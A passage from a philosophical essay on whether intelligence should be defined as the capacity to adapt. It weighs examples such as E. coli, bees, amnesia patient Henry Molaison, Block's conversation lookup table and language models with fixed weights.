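People who told the original story judged the whole animal by one small part of her behaviour. Judging her general intelligence by her memory for nests would also be a mistake, since nearly all the flexibility in these studies involves feeding her young. She adapts to a wider range of changes than *E. coli* does, but her range is still narrow.

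### Ways to answer the objection

One answer is that intelligence comes in degrees. A bacterium could have a tiny amount of intelligence although nobody would call it intelligent, just as ice has a temperature although nobody would call it warm. This explains why it sounds obvious that bacteria aren't intelligent. Treating intelligence as a matter of degree also suits a definition meant for comparing systems.

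If intelligence comes in degrees, we still need to say what is being measured. If we score systems by how precisely they adjust, *E. coli* does extremely well. If we count any useful change, a person becomes slightly more intelligent by getting a tan. Appealing to degrees makes it easier to accept a low score for bacteria without explaining why their score should be low.

Another answer is that only learning within a lifetime counts. This excludes the thermostat and the cuckoo's inborn sense of direction. Whether it excludes *E. coli* depends on what counts as learning. The cell stores information from experience and uses it, which is learning in a weak sense. But in Ashby's terms, it is using a mechanism it already had, as a person does when shivering. After a thousand changes in concentration, it deals with the next one as it dealt with the first, whereas the wasp on the slope did something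 different after six failures.

If we require an intelligent system to learn new ways of coping, we can exclude bacteria, tanning and eyes that adjust to the dark. But we still have to include Ashby's homeostat, a device built around four magnets, because it finds new settings when someone reverses its wiring. It would be odd to call the device intelligent for that, so learning isn't enough for intelligence either.

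The homeostat can learn very little, which suggests that intelligence also requires breadth. Chen objects that viruses and tardigrades would still qualify under this requirement. But a definition that also requires learning, such as Wang's, excludes them.

Chen's other example is small jumping spiders, which use different movements to catch different prey. Chen says that people usually credit such animals with little or no intelligence, though people who have watched one may disagree. A spider that inherits all its hunting methods is like the tardigrade. But if it works some of them out from experience, many people would say that it has some intelligence, and it would also have some under the definition.

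Breadth is hard to measure, however. *E. coli* copes with an enormous number of environments if every concentration of aspartate counts as a different one, but the same few chemical reactions deal with all of them. We can borrow the idea behind the check for similar games used in designing ARC-AGI-3, and count a new situation only if the system has to learn something different to cope with it. The bacterium's ten-thousandfold range then counts as one situation, while learning to cook and to drive counts as at least two.

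This rule also shows a problem with Chen's suggestion for measuring adaptation in AI. Chen imagines training a person and an AI system to recognize faces in Japan, then testing them on faces in Kenya or the Netherlands. The test would be exact, but a system could pass it in every country and still be unable to do anything except recognize faces.

Gignac and Szodorai think requiring a "novel goal", as their own definition does, is more precise than requiring a wide range of environments. Their definition also requires perceptual and cognitive processes. Tanning clearly doesn't meet this requirement, but it is less clear whether bacteria do, because biologists disagree about how simple cognition can be.

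Michael Levin and other researchers who study simple organisms accept that bacteria are intelligent in a minimal sense. In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer criticize scientists for assuming that cognition in living things resembles what a digital computer does. If we start from living things instead, it seems natural to look for the simplest case in which something senses its surroundings, remembers them and acts on any change, as *E. coli* does.

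The same description fits some very simple machines. An ordinary thermostat has no memory, but an engineer could easily add a chip that stores the last reading and turns the heating down if the room is warming quickly. Someone who wants to call bacteria intelligent but not thermostats could count only living things, since a bacterium has to keep itself alive and a thermostat doesn't. But this would exclude every machine, however much it could learn.

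A minimal concept is still useful to a biologist studying how brains evolved from simpler systems, but it is much less useful for deciding whether wasps are more intelligent than beetles, because both qualify. It also has the same problem as Spencer's account of intelligence. Spencer treated so much of life as adjustment that he couldn't say where intelligence begins.

I think the most convincing defence is that a system is more intelligent the more kinds of new situation it can learn to deal with. Bacteria then score close to zero, the homeostat slightly higher and the digger wasp higher again. This defence gives up the claim that adapting to anything at all is enough for intelligence, but few supporters of the adaptation view need that claim. Stern required "general" adaptability in 1912, and Wang's conditions exclude systems that can take on only one kind of task.

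### Are people specialists too?

If people are narrow, then saying that narrow systems have little or no intelligence implies the same about people. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and three colleagues argue that people are narrow. They say that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and handling objects. These tasks feel easy to us but are hard for computers. Chess feels hard to us, but programmers found it much easier to build a machine that plays chess than one that walks.

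Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. They say he is not good at chess compared with the best computers. It is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does. We call him good because we compare him with other people. LeCun makes the same point in a conversation with Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (2026). He says that if our intelligence were general, you couldn't buy a $30 gadget that beats you at chess.

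People can also specialize in almost anything, from plumbing to medicine, which seems to make them general in another way. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that the ability to specialize is important, but they think this argument is circular because it defines "general" by what people can do and then concludes that people are general. We don't notice the tasks we can't learn. For example, people can't find their way by echoes nearly as well as some animals can.

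They therefore want AI researchers to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of general intelligence. A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to do better than people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They propose to measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. The system wouldn't have to do everything at once. A medical student could become either a surgeon or a radiologist, but someone who tried to be both would probably be worse at each. Similarly, they would use one AI system to predict the structures of proteins and another to fold laundry.

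They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's idea of skill-acquisition efficiency, but they object to calling it general and to using people as the standard. Speed alone can't be the measure, because *E. coli* adjusts to a small change in a few seconds, faster than anyone learns plumbing. The definition excludes *E. coli* only by also requiring adaptation across a wide range of tasks.

That range includes everything people can do, so human abilities still set much of the target. It also includes tasks outside the human range that have "utility", a term Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. They mention economic value and the agreement of society as possible criteria, which could give very different ranges. A system that learned to understand whale song might have little economic value, but many people would still think it was worth having.

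### Could a brain learn anything?

LeCun had made similar claims in a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, a point that the no-free-lunch theorem supports. But he argued that a brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and so could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

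Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general. They don't think it's obvious that brains are like Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if they were, because people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can learn only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

An example shows how tiny the fraction is. A lamp is connected to 30 switches and lights up for some settings but not for others, with no pattern. The switches have more than a billion settings, so if you memorized one every second without sleeping, you would need about 34 years to learn them all. With 40 switches, you would need about 35,000 years. Most of the possible rules for the lamp have no useful pattern, so you could never learn most of them.

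This is a good reason to deny that people can learn every possible rule. But no other finite system could learn most of these rules either, so it doesn't show that people are narrow compared with anything else. If "general" means able to learn every possible task in a reasonable time, nothing is general, and the word is useless for comparing a person with a wasp.

Hassabis's meaning has the opposite problem. BF, a programming language with only eight commands, can express any program, so a computer that runs it is also a Turing machine if it has unlimited memory. But the computer doesn't learn anything until someone writes a program that learns. Being able to run the right program doesn't mean a system can find it, and Ashby's machines showed how long finding it can take.

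Hassabis has a better argument about chess. He finds it amazing that people invented the game, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Carlsen's defeats show a limit on how well people can play, but people can still learn to play. People also designed the $30 gadget that beats him. If changing our surroundings is a way of adapting, as Sternberg says, then people adapted to the difficulty of chess by building chess computers. They also learned to use echoes by building sonar.

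However, no individual could build a 747 from scratch, so this argument makes humanity look broader than any one human. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) explicitly includes both individuals and civilizations in its discussion of human intelligence. A comparison between a person and a machine depends heavily on whether the person can use a library, a computer or the help of a thousand engineers. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) lists access to tools among the reasons "human-level" has no fixed meaning.

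### Is there a natural threshold?

If breadth had a natural threshold, we could use it to separate intelligent systems from unintelligent ones. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* proposes a sharp distinction of this kind, based on what happens to a system's "intelligence density" as the range of possible inputs grows without limit. Under this test, a system knows its domain if the density keeps growing, but not if it shrinks to zero.

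Suppose one child has memorized the times tables up to 12, while another has learned a method for multiplying any two numbers. As the range of numbers grows, the first child can answer a smaller share of the questions, but the second child's method still works. This difference between memorizing and generalizing is important, and it doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. But a program that only multiplies can use the second child's method too, so generalizing within one domain doesn't make a system broad.

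One could instead use human breadth as the threshold. *What General Intelligence Requires* points out that human intelligence is the only general intelligence we can study, so it tries to separate what any general intelligence would need from what people merely happen to have. This is sensible, since someone who had seen only penguins might conclude that birds can't fly. But even a perfect list of requirements wouldn't show that human breadth is a natural threshold. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that human abilities reflect adaptation to a narrow range of natural and cultural tasks, and calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison, not a definition.

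None of these proposals gives a natural threshold for breadth, so how broadly a system must adapt to count as intelligent has to depend on why we are asking. A thermostat that learns when a family gets up may be intelligent enough for someone who wants a warm kitchen at seven, but someone who wants help looking after an elderly parent needs a system that can deal with a fall, a broken kettle or a change of medicine.

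We can still make some comparisons without choosing a purpose. If one system can learn everything that another can, and more, it has more breadth whatever we want it for. A person can learn when the family gets up, as the thermostat does, and can also learn to repair the kettle, so the person has more breadth. A bat and a person are harder to compare, because each can learn things that the other can't, at least without tools, so we have to decide which of those things matter. Most people would put the person far ahead, because they care much more about language and tools than about catching moths in the dark.

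## Can something be intelligent without adapting?

The capacity to adapt might be necessary for intelligence even if adapting to one kind of change isn't enough. To show that it isn't necessary, a critic needs an example of something intelligent that can't adapt, not just something that rarely does. A woman who has lived in the same village for thirty years may never have had to find a new way home, but if the bridge she uses washed away, she would probably find one within the hour.

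In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin offer two possible examples of intelligence without adaptation, the resilient expert and the fragile genius. They agree with Pei Wang that dealing efficiently with too little knowledge and too few resources is a key sign of intelligence. But they think some intelligent systems avoid these shortages and others cope badly with them.

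### The bee and the composer

A resilient expert knows so much, and has so many ways of solving each problem, that it always has one that works. Crosby and Shevlin give the example of a bee, which can switch to another method of finding its way when one fails. Bees recognize landmarks and track the sun's position. On overcast days they can use the polarization of light (the direction in which light waves vibrate), because it depends on where the sun is. Dedicated brain cells also record how fast and in what direction they have flown. If a bee flies 300 metres east and then 400 metres north, it can tell from this record that the hive is 500 metres away, roughly to the south-west.

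Nematode worms and shellfish that never move also have few problems they can't handle, but only because they need little and live in stable surroundings. Crosby and Shevlin call them resilient idiots. They think a bee is intelligent, even though it rarely lacks anything it needs for navigation, because its reliability depends on a great deal of knowledge and equipment.

However, bees do adapt. They aren't born knowing what the trees around their hive look like, and if a beekeeper moves the hive to another valley, they have to learn new landmarks. They do inherit some of the abilities they navigate with, such as reading polarized light. By the standard in Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, learning the landmarks takes intelligence, but an inborn ability is only instinct, however complex it is.

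A bee could also have enough knowledge and resources to navigate but not enough for other tasks, which is enough to meet Wang's condition. Crosby and Shevlin reply that we can imagine an expert with plenty of knowledge and resources in every domain.

The extreme case would be a table listing a good response to every possible situation. A comment on Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, uses such a table against a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. A large enough table would meet this definition. It would have to be enormous, since a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But if someone did build the table, few people would call it intelligent, because it only looks things up. Any intelligence seems to belong to whoever worked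 out the entries. The all-round expert is therefore a convincing counterexample only if it does more than look things up, and much of what we would naturally add, such as working out an answer to an unexpected question, involves adapting.

The fragile genius is a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get food, clothes or even the materials for composing. The composer depends entirely on other people's help and adapts badly under Wang's conditions, but is clearly intelligent.

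The composer lacks breadth but still adapts when composing. Nobody is born able to write for an orchestra, and a composer who hears that a passage doesn't work will change it. Someone who wrote symphonies without learning or revising would be a better counterexample, but would also be more like a music box than like any composer we know of.

Crosby and Shevlin add that most of us are fragile geniuses. Without technology and other people's knowledge, we would struggle to find food, build a shelter or treat an injury. Yet by specializing, people have developed skills that neolithic ancestors could not have imagined, such as doing quantum mechanics and making baked Alaska. This is a good argument against equating intelligence with the ability to survive alone in a forest, but it is weaker against a definition based on learning, since a physicist has usually spent decades learning from other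 people.

If success at complex tasks counted for more, as Crosby and Shevlin want, the composer would get credit for the symphonies. But Deep Blue would also get credit for its chess, which Wang and David Fogel both wanted to avoid.

### Does past learning count?

Wang's 2022 paper on measuring intelligence contains an answer to these examples, although it doesn't mention bees or composers. Wang measures intelligence by how a system's ability changes with experience, and calls the ability itself "skill" or "expertise". By this measure, the symphonies show the composer's skill, but we would need to know how quickly that skill developed to judge the composer's intelligence.

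Wang argues that people easily confuse current ability with speed of learning because humans all start from a similar point. If two ten-year-olds began with about the same abilities, the one who can do more now has probably learned faster. Stern's intelligence quotient relied on this, since mental age divided by actual age is a rate of improvement. We can't infer this about a computer program, because it may have been just as capable when it was installed.

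But measuring intelligence as a rate of learning causes trouble with adults. A surgeon may operate no better at sixty than she did at fifty, but that doesn't mean she has no intelligence. A natural reply is that she would still learn quickly if the hospital bought an unfamiliar surgical robot. We should therefore look at how quickly she would learn something new, even if her usual work no longer teaches her anything.

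Now suppose she really couldn't learn anything new. The definition could still count her as intelligent because she acquired her skill through experience, but this would make intelligence depend on a system's history in a strange way. Suppose a program learns to diagnose diseases, stops learning for good, and is then copied onto another computer. The two programs give the same answers to every question, but if past learning were what counted, only the original would be intelligent, because the copy never learned anything. Past learning is often good evidence that a system can adapt, but it isn't a substitute for being able to adapt.

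Wang therefore has to say that an expert who can no longer learn anything has skill but no intelligence. Many people would disagree, and *A General Theory of Intelligence* acknowledges that in everyday speech "intelligence" covers both solving problems and learning how to solve them. The two usually occur together in people but often don't in machines, so Wang wants separate words for them. He argues in his 2019 article that a working definition need not cover every common use of a word. That is reasonable, but the definition loses some of the similarity to ordinary usage that Carnap asked for, since a patient can correctly call a surgeon intelligent after a difficult operation in ordinary English.

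### What practice does and does not improve

Gignac and Szodorai reject adaptation as a definition of intelligence, but agree with Wang that expertise isn't intelligence. They define achievement as what someone has accomplished in a field through teaching or practice, and expertise as mastery gained through a great deal of practice. Intelligence shows in tasks that a person hasn't practised. They mention the saying that intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do. People often credit it to Piaget, but nobody has found a definite source.

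The most striking evidence comes from research on digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing or seeing them once. Most adults manage about seven. William Chase and Anders Ericsson described two students, known as DD and SF, who practised for about 250 hours. DD reached 68 digits and SF reached 82. After another 350 hours, DD reached 106.

SF was a keen runner, and he remembered many groups of digits as running times. He turned 3492, for example, into 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast time for a mile. This method doesn't help with a list of letters. In a later study that Gignac and Szodorai cite, training people's digit span did not improve their letter span. Practising with digits they could see did not even improve their memory for digits they heard.

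An ordinary memory test would therefore badly mislead a psychologist who didn't know about SF's practice. A milder version of this problem affects Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a 36-question test of abstract reasoning. People who took it three times, about 45 days apart, got about two more questions right each time. Eye-tracking research found that such gains came largely from better test-taking strategies, not better reasoning.

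These studies are good evidence that a practised skill can be a poor guide to a person's other abilities. They don't show that expertise can exist without adaptation, because DD and SF adapted a great deal. They changed through experience until they could do something almost nobody else could, although the skill they gained was extremely narrow.

Gignac and Szodorai also argue that intelligence involves much more than learning. In a test of inspection time, two vertical lines appear briefly on a screen and the person says which is longer. A typical healthy adult needs to see them for about 45 milliseconds. The task requires almost no knowledge and doesn't depend on learning, but people who need less time tend to do better on complex mental tests (the correlation is about −0.50). A widely used model of human abilities lists 17 broad abilities, and learning efficiency is only one of them.

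This is a problem for anyone who thinks intelligence tests measure only learning. But the people who judged the lines quickly could also learn, so it isn't an example of intelligence without the capacity to adapt. A camera that compared two lines in a thousandth of a second wouldn't be intelligent.

### A man who formed few lasting memories

Severe amnesia seems to provide a better example of intelligence without adaptation. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed part of 27-year-old Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides, to treat his epilepsy. For the rest of his life, Molaison formed very few lasting memories of new facts or events. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112 when he was examined in April 1955, compared with 104 before the operation. At the same examination, he gave the date as March 1953 and his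 age as 27.

Molaison could still adapt to a new task for short periods, but he couldn't retain the method he had found. Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he did so for about fifteen minutes. He explained that he only had to remember the 8, because the three digits add up to 17, and subtracting 8 leaves 9, which divides into 5 and 4. A minute or so later, after Milner had changed the subject, he had forgotten the number, the method and the fact that she had given him a number.

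He could also still learn some skills. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, which most people find very awkward at first. Over three days he got much better at it and kept his improvement overnight, even though he didn't remember having done it before.

Molaison's amnesia therefore removed most of his ability to adapt by remembering new facts and events. He could still adjust within a task, improve at some skills and use what he had learned before the operation.

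Molaison's normal IQ is also less surprising than it sounds. Gignac and Szodorai point out that a psychologist can spend at most about 90 minutes on a thorough intelligence test, so the tests measure learning only in a limited way. They can't measure what someone learns over a month. Molaison scored 67 on a separate memory test, where the average is 100, and he needed other people to look after him in everyday life. His case is strong evidence that a person can reason well without forming lasting memories, but he still had to keep each question in mind long enough to answer it.

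### Language models with fixed weights

Language models have a similar limitation, because their parameters usually stay fixed after release. Wang says that in machine learning in general, a system's ability rises during training and then levels off. By his measure, the system has no intelligence once it stops improving.

But a language model can learn during a conversation. Suppose you tell it that in your family, "to blick" means to leave a party without saying goodbye. It can then write a story in which an uncle blicks at midnight, and change the story if you explain that only adults can blick. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model uses your explanation each time it produces another word, but it can use only a limited amount of text, called its context window. Gignac and Szodorai compare this window to human short-term memory.

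| | Molaison after the operation | Language model with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Uses what it learned earlier | Yes | Yes, from training |
| Adjusts within a task | Yes | Yes, within its context window |
| Remembers new facts later | Very few | Only if software saves them |
| Improves a skill through days of practice | Yes, at least for some movements | Not in its weights |

The comparison has limits because a context window can hold a whole book, far more than anyone can keep in mind at once, and software can give a model its old notes at the start of every conversation.

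One might object that the model is only using a mechanism it already had, as *E. coli* does when it adjusts its receptors. The model's weights do already contain the mechanism, but it is much broader than the bacterium's. *E. coli* can adjust to the concentration of a few chemicals, while the model can pick up a new word, the rules of an invented card game or the way a supplier writes dates. The results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this, since models did much better at unfamiliar games when the software kept more of what they had already worked out.

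A language model is therefore a poor example of intelligence without adaptation. It looks like one only if we count the weights alone as the model, and weights can't solve problems until a computer runs them on text.

### Learning after release

Some researchers want models to keep learning after release by changing their weights, an approach usually called continual learning. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one.

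A network with a single weight might do task A perfectly when the weight is 2 and task B perfectly when it is 5. If the network learns A and then trains only on B, the weight moves from 2 to 5 and the network can no longer do A. A compromise of 3.5 would be wrong for both. Real networks have many weights, so one remedy is to protect those that matter most for A and let the others change. In 2020, Crosby and Shevlin wrote that research on continual learning was still at an early stage, and that lifelong, cumulative and open-ended learning was a long way off.

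In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) define agency as the capacity to act on predictions. Intelligence, in their account, also requires a system to learn from its interactions, monitor whether its learning still works, and adapt when it doesn't. Adapting here means widening or reorganizing the range of inputs the system can take in, actions it can take and results it can dependably achieve. They conclude that current AI has agency but not intelligence, because its designers fix these ranges in advance.

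They also propose a way to detect when a system needs to adapt. They calculate

P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

- S is the system's state, A is its action, and S′ is the state that follows.
- H is uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit.
- MI is how much of the uncertainty about S′ disappears once we know S and A.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and someone presses its switch half the time, at random. The lamp's state (S), the person's action (A) and the lamp's next state (S′) each have 1 bit of uncertainty, for a total of 3. If you know whether the lamp was on and whether the person pressed the switch, you know whether it is on now. That removes 1 of the 3 bits, so P is 1/3. If a loose wire then makes the lamp go on and off at random, knowing S and A doesn't help you predict S′, and P falls to 0.

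Hafez and colleagues tested this on a simulated running animal whose control programs had finished learning. They disturbed it in eight ways, such as changing the forces on it or adding noise to its observations. Using P and related measures, they detected 89 percent of the disturbances, compared with 44 percent when they looked only at the reward the animal earned. They also detected them sooner, with a typical delay of 42 time windows instead of 184. But the control programs stayed fixed throughout. They designed a way for the monitor to adjust the animal's observations and actions, but did not test it. The experiment is evidence that a machine can detect when its old behaviour has stopped working, which is useful, but the machine still has to find a better behaviour.

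The conclusion about current AI in general seems too strong. A language model working as a programming agent can add to its abilities by writing and using a new tool during a job. It can also test its work and try another approach when the tests fail. These changes can last if the software saves the tools and notes. AI systems in 2026 can therefore accumulate knowledge in files after release, although a released model's weights normally stay the same.

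### A test from mathematics

In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was much less evidence of intelligence. Developers often tested systems on questions they had trained them on, or on very similar ones. In an analysis of 29 language models, those that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.56. Psychologists call a similar pattern in people general intelligence, but Gignac and Szodorai suggested that "artificial general achievement" might be a better name for the pattern in AI.

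Problems that nobody has solved are a better test, because a model can't have seen the answers. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was one such problem. It concerns rules that move every point in a space according to polynomial formulas. For example, the rule that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) changes the shapes of small regions but not their areas, and you can undo it by subtracting x² from the second coordinate. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial rule multiplies every small area, or volume in three dimensions, by the same nonzero factor, then another polynomial rule can undo it.

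By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. That month, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

One can still describe a language model's solution to an unsolved problem as achievement. Language models train on an enormous amount of mathematics, including many solved problems. Every list of digits that SF memorized was also new to him, but he had practised that kind of task for hundreds of hours, and we don't take each new list as further evidence of his intelligence. Perhaps an unsolved problem is likewise a new example of a kind of task that a well-trained model has already practised.

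The comparison fails, however, because SF had a method that worked on nearly any list of digits. Nobody had a method for settling the Jacobian conjecture, and mathematicians with decades of practice had failed. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the capacity to achieve novel goals, and it is hard to think of a clearer example of a novel goal than settling this conjecture. If years of training made this result mere achievement, the same would be true of new proofs by human mathematicians, who also train for years. It is therefore more convincing to count the result as evidence of intelligence, at least in mathematics.

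A model with fixed weights can still adapt while it works on a problem. It can try an idea, find out why it fails and use what it has learned in the next attempt, because the failed attempt is still in its context. Its success on a hard problem is therefore not evidence of intelligence without adaptation. The fixed weights matter once the problem is solved. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about whether AI has reached human-level intelligence, calls such intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", and solving a hard problem is a different ability from getting better by having solved it. A mathematician who had solved the same problem would probably start the next one with a better idea of where to look, but a model that started with an empty context would be no better than before, unless someone gave it notes from the earlier work or trained it again.

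## Is adaptation intelligence itself, or only one of its results?

A mathematician who solves one hard problem and then approaches the next one better has adapted. We may explain why she learned so much from the first problem by saying that she is very intelligent. This explanation treats intelligence as a cause and adaptation as one of its effects, and we don't usually define a cause by its effects. For example, measles causes spots, which a doctor can use as evidence of the disease, but we define measles as an infection.

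Chen objects to defining intelligence as adaptation, writing that "successful adaptation is more the result of intelligence than its definition." We can infer that a system is intelligent by watching it adapt, but in Chen's view this doesn't explain why we count abstract reasoning as intelligent, or how a person and a machine that adapt equally well might still differ in intelligence.

Chen is right that successful adaptation is only evidence of intelligence. A woman who moves to Finland may be getting on well a year later because she has learned Finnish, or because her husband translates everything. But most supporters define intelligence as the capacity to adapt, which is different from the results of that capacity. Strength, for example, is the capacity to lift and push things. Lifting a piano is a result of strength, yet it is hard to say what strength is without mentioning lifting or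 something similar.

This reply limits how much intelligence can explain. If being intelligent means being able to adapt, "She adapted because she is intelligent" resembles the explanation given by a would-be doctor in a Molière play, that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to make people sleep. Her intelligence does explain a little more than that, because it rules out luck and the helpful husband and leads us to expect that she would also manage in Peru. But it doesn't tell us how she adapts. Physiologists can explain strength by describing muscles, and psychologists may one day explain adaptability in a similar way. We would then have to decide whether "intelligence" should mean the capacity to adapt or whatever makes that capacity possible.

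### What minds are for

In *Naturalism and teleology*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) proposed an influential explanation of why minds exist. He argued that the function of cognition is to help an agent cope with complex surroundings, a view he called the environmental complexity thesis. He calls an environment complex if it varies a great deal. A tapeworm lives in fairly uniform surroundings, while a crow has to deal with weather, rivals, traffic and food that turns up in different places.

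Godfrey-Smith distinguishes a theory of what minds consist of from a theory of what they do for their owners, and his thesis concerns only what they do. According to a review in Times Higher Education, it doesn't depend on any particular theory of how thought works. The thesis looks like a useful premise for supporters of the adaptation view, who argue from what intelligence is for to what it is, but it covers only what intelligence is for.

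A thing's function doesn't always define it. The function of a heart is to pump blood, but a heart stopped during surgery is still a heart, and the machine that pumps the blood in the meantime is not one. Knowing what hearts are for helps to explain why animals have them, but it doesn't tell us exactly which things are hearts. By contrast, anything built to pump is a pump, whatever its parts. The environmental complexity thesis could be true whether "intelligence" works like "heart" or like "pump". A supporter of the adaptation view therefore needs some other reason to treat "intelligence" like "pump", such as wanting to compare people with octopuses and machines, whose insides are very different from ours.

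Lyon's *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* presents evidence that the thesis is useful even for bacteria. But Turner, Morgan and Griffiths's *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* contrasts it with signal detection theory, which suggests that minds use biases to take advantage of regularities in their environment.

Suppose that one in every hundred rustles a sparrow hears is a hawk. The sparrow loses one mouthful of seeds whenever it flies away, and getting caught is as bad as losing 1,000 mouthfuls. If it ignores every rustle, it loses an average of 10 mouthfuls per rustle. If it always flies away, it loses only one. Perfect hearing would save it at most another 0.99 mouthfuls per rustle, and the extra brain tissue might use more food than that. The sparrow can therefore cope well with hawks by fleeing from every rustle, without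 having to recognize a hawk.

### A machine with every answer

The sparrow gets a good result with very little thought. Anil Seth, who developed a variation on Godfrey-Smith's thesis, distinguishes describing behaviour from describing the mechanism behind it. We can imagine a trivial mechanism producing brilliant behaviour.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described such a case. His machine holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour, and it works like this:

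1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. They keep only those in which the second speaker's replies make sense.
2. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

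The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster." If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other, but anyone who saw only the moves would think Jones was a genius.

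Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He doesn't require the process to be human. If Martians talked and traded with us, and their psychologists discovered that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, he would still call the Martians intelligent. He denies intelligence only to a system whose processing is too simple.

Taken literally, the machine adapts. If you mention that your dog is called Biscuit and ask forty minutes later what to buy for the dog's birthday, the machine may suggest a bowl with "Biscuit" painted on it, because every conversation it can still choose from includes your earlier remark. Its record of the conversation changes with experience, and the change makes its later replies fit better. This adaptation isn't narrow either, since the machine can discuss any subject.

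One reply uses Ashby's distinction between using a mechanism and acquiring one. The machine already had a suitable remark about Biscuit before you spoke, so the conversation only determined which remark it retrieved. Another reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He then supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure he admits is arbitrary. An hour-long conversation might contain 100 sentences, so the number of possible conversations is 10¹⁵ raised to the 100th power, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Even if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe stored a whole conversation, the table would need 10¹⁴²⁰ universes.

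The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then vary, but by the same figures that still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, far too many to store.

Wang's definition excludes the machine because it never runs short of knowledge or resources during the conversation. The machine is also useless after the hour its table covers, while a person could keep talking. Block points out that people can't keep talking forever either, and that programmers could in principle make a table for a conversation of any fixed length.

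Block also has a reply to the argument from size. He was attacking the claim that intelligence simply means the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about meaning. This reply is good against a definition offered as the exact meaning of a word, but weaker against an explication in Carnap's sense, which has to be useful for the systems that scientists study. Block considers this possibility too, but says nobody had given any reason to think the behavioural definition would be useful to science.

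He also argues that adding a limit on resources gives him what he wanted. AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described the task of intelligence as averting an explosion of search. With ten options at each step, for example, there are a million ways to take six steps, and each further step multiplies that number by ten. If we define intelligence as sensible behaviour without such an explosion, our definition includes something about how the system produces its behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself.

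Block also thinks this condition is either too strict or too weak. If an intelligent system must avoid the explosion completely, people may not qualify, since our brains may only delay it long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, a sufficiently compressed table might count as intelligent in a short conversation. This problem is less troubling if intelligence comes in degrees, because a system could then count as more intelligent the more slowly its resource needs grow as its tasks get longer. And the more entries the programmers replace with general rules to compress the table, the less it resembles the mindless machine Block asked us to imagine.

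Supporters of the adaptation view can accept that the process matters, because they already say that two chess programs that play the same moves may differ in intelligence if only one of them learned to play. Block himself suggests that what his machine lacks may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to definitions based only on success. Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent by its rewards, so an agent that happened to contain the right table could score extremely well.

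### Looking inside

A definition can also directly specify what an intelligent system must contain. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire, compress and use, with limited resources, information that helps a system predict or control whatever matters to its survival or goals. The definition excludes "a large random table" and "a brittle policy" (a way of acting that stops working when conditions change).

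The proposal includes a small worked example in which three agents choose between two actions. One bit of information determines which action is right, and another bit is irrelevant. The agents could be birds choosing berries, where colour shows whether a berry is safe and leaf shape is irrelevant. One bird learns the rule about colour, another memorizes all four combinations of colour and leaf shape, and the third pays attention only to leaf shape.

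| | Bits stored | Useful bits | Right in training | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Memorizes every combination | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Remembers only the leaf | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 |

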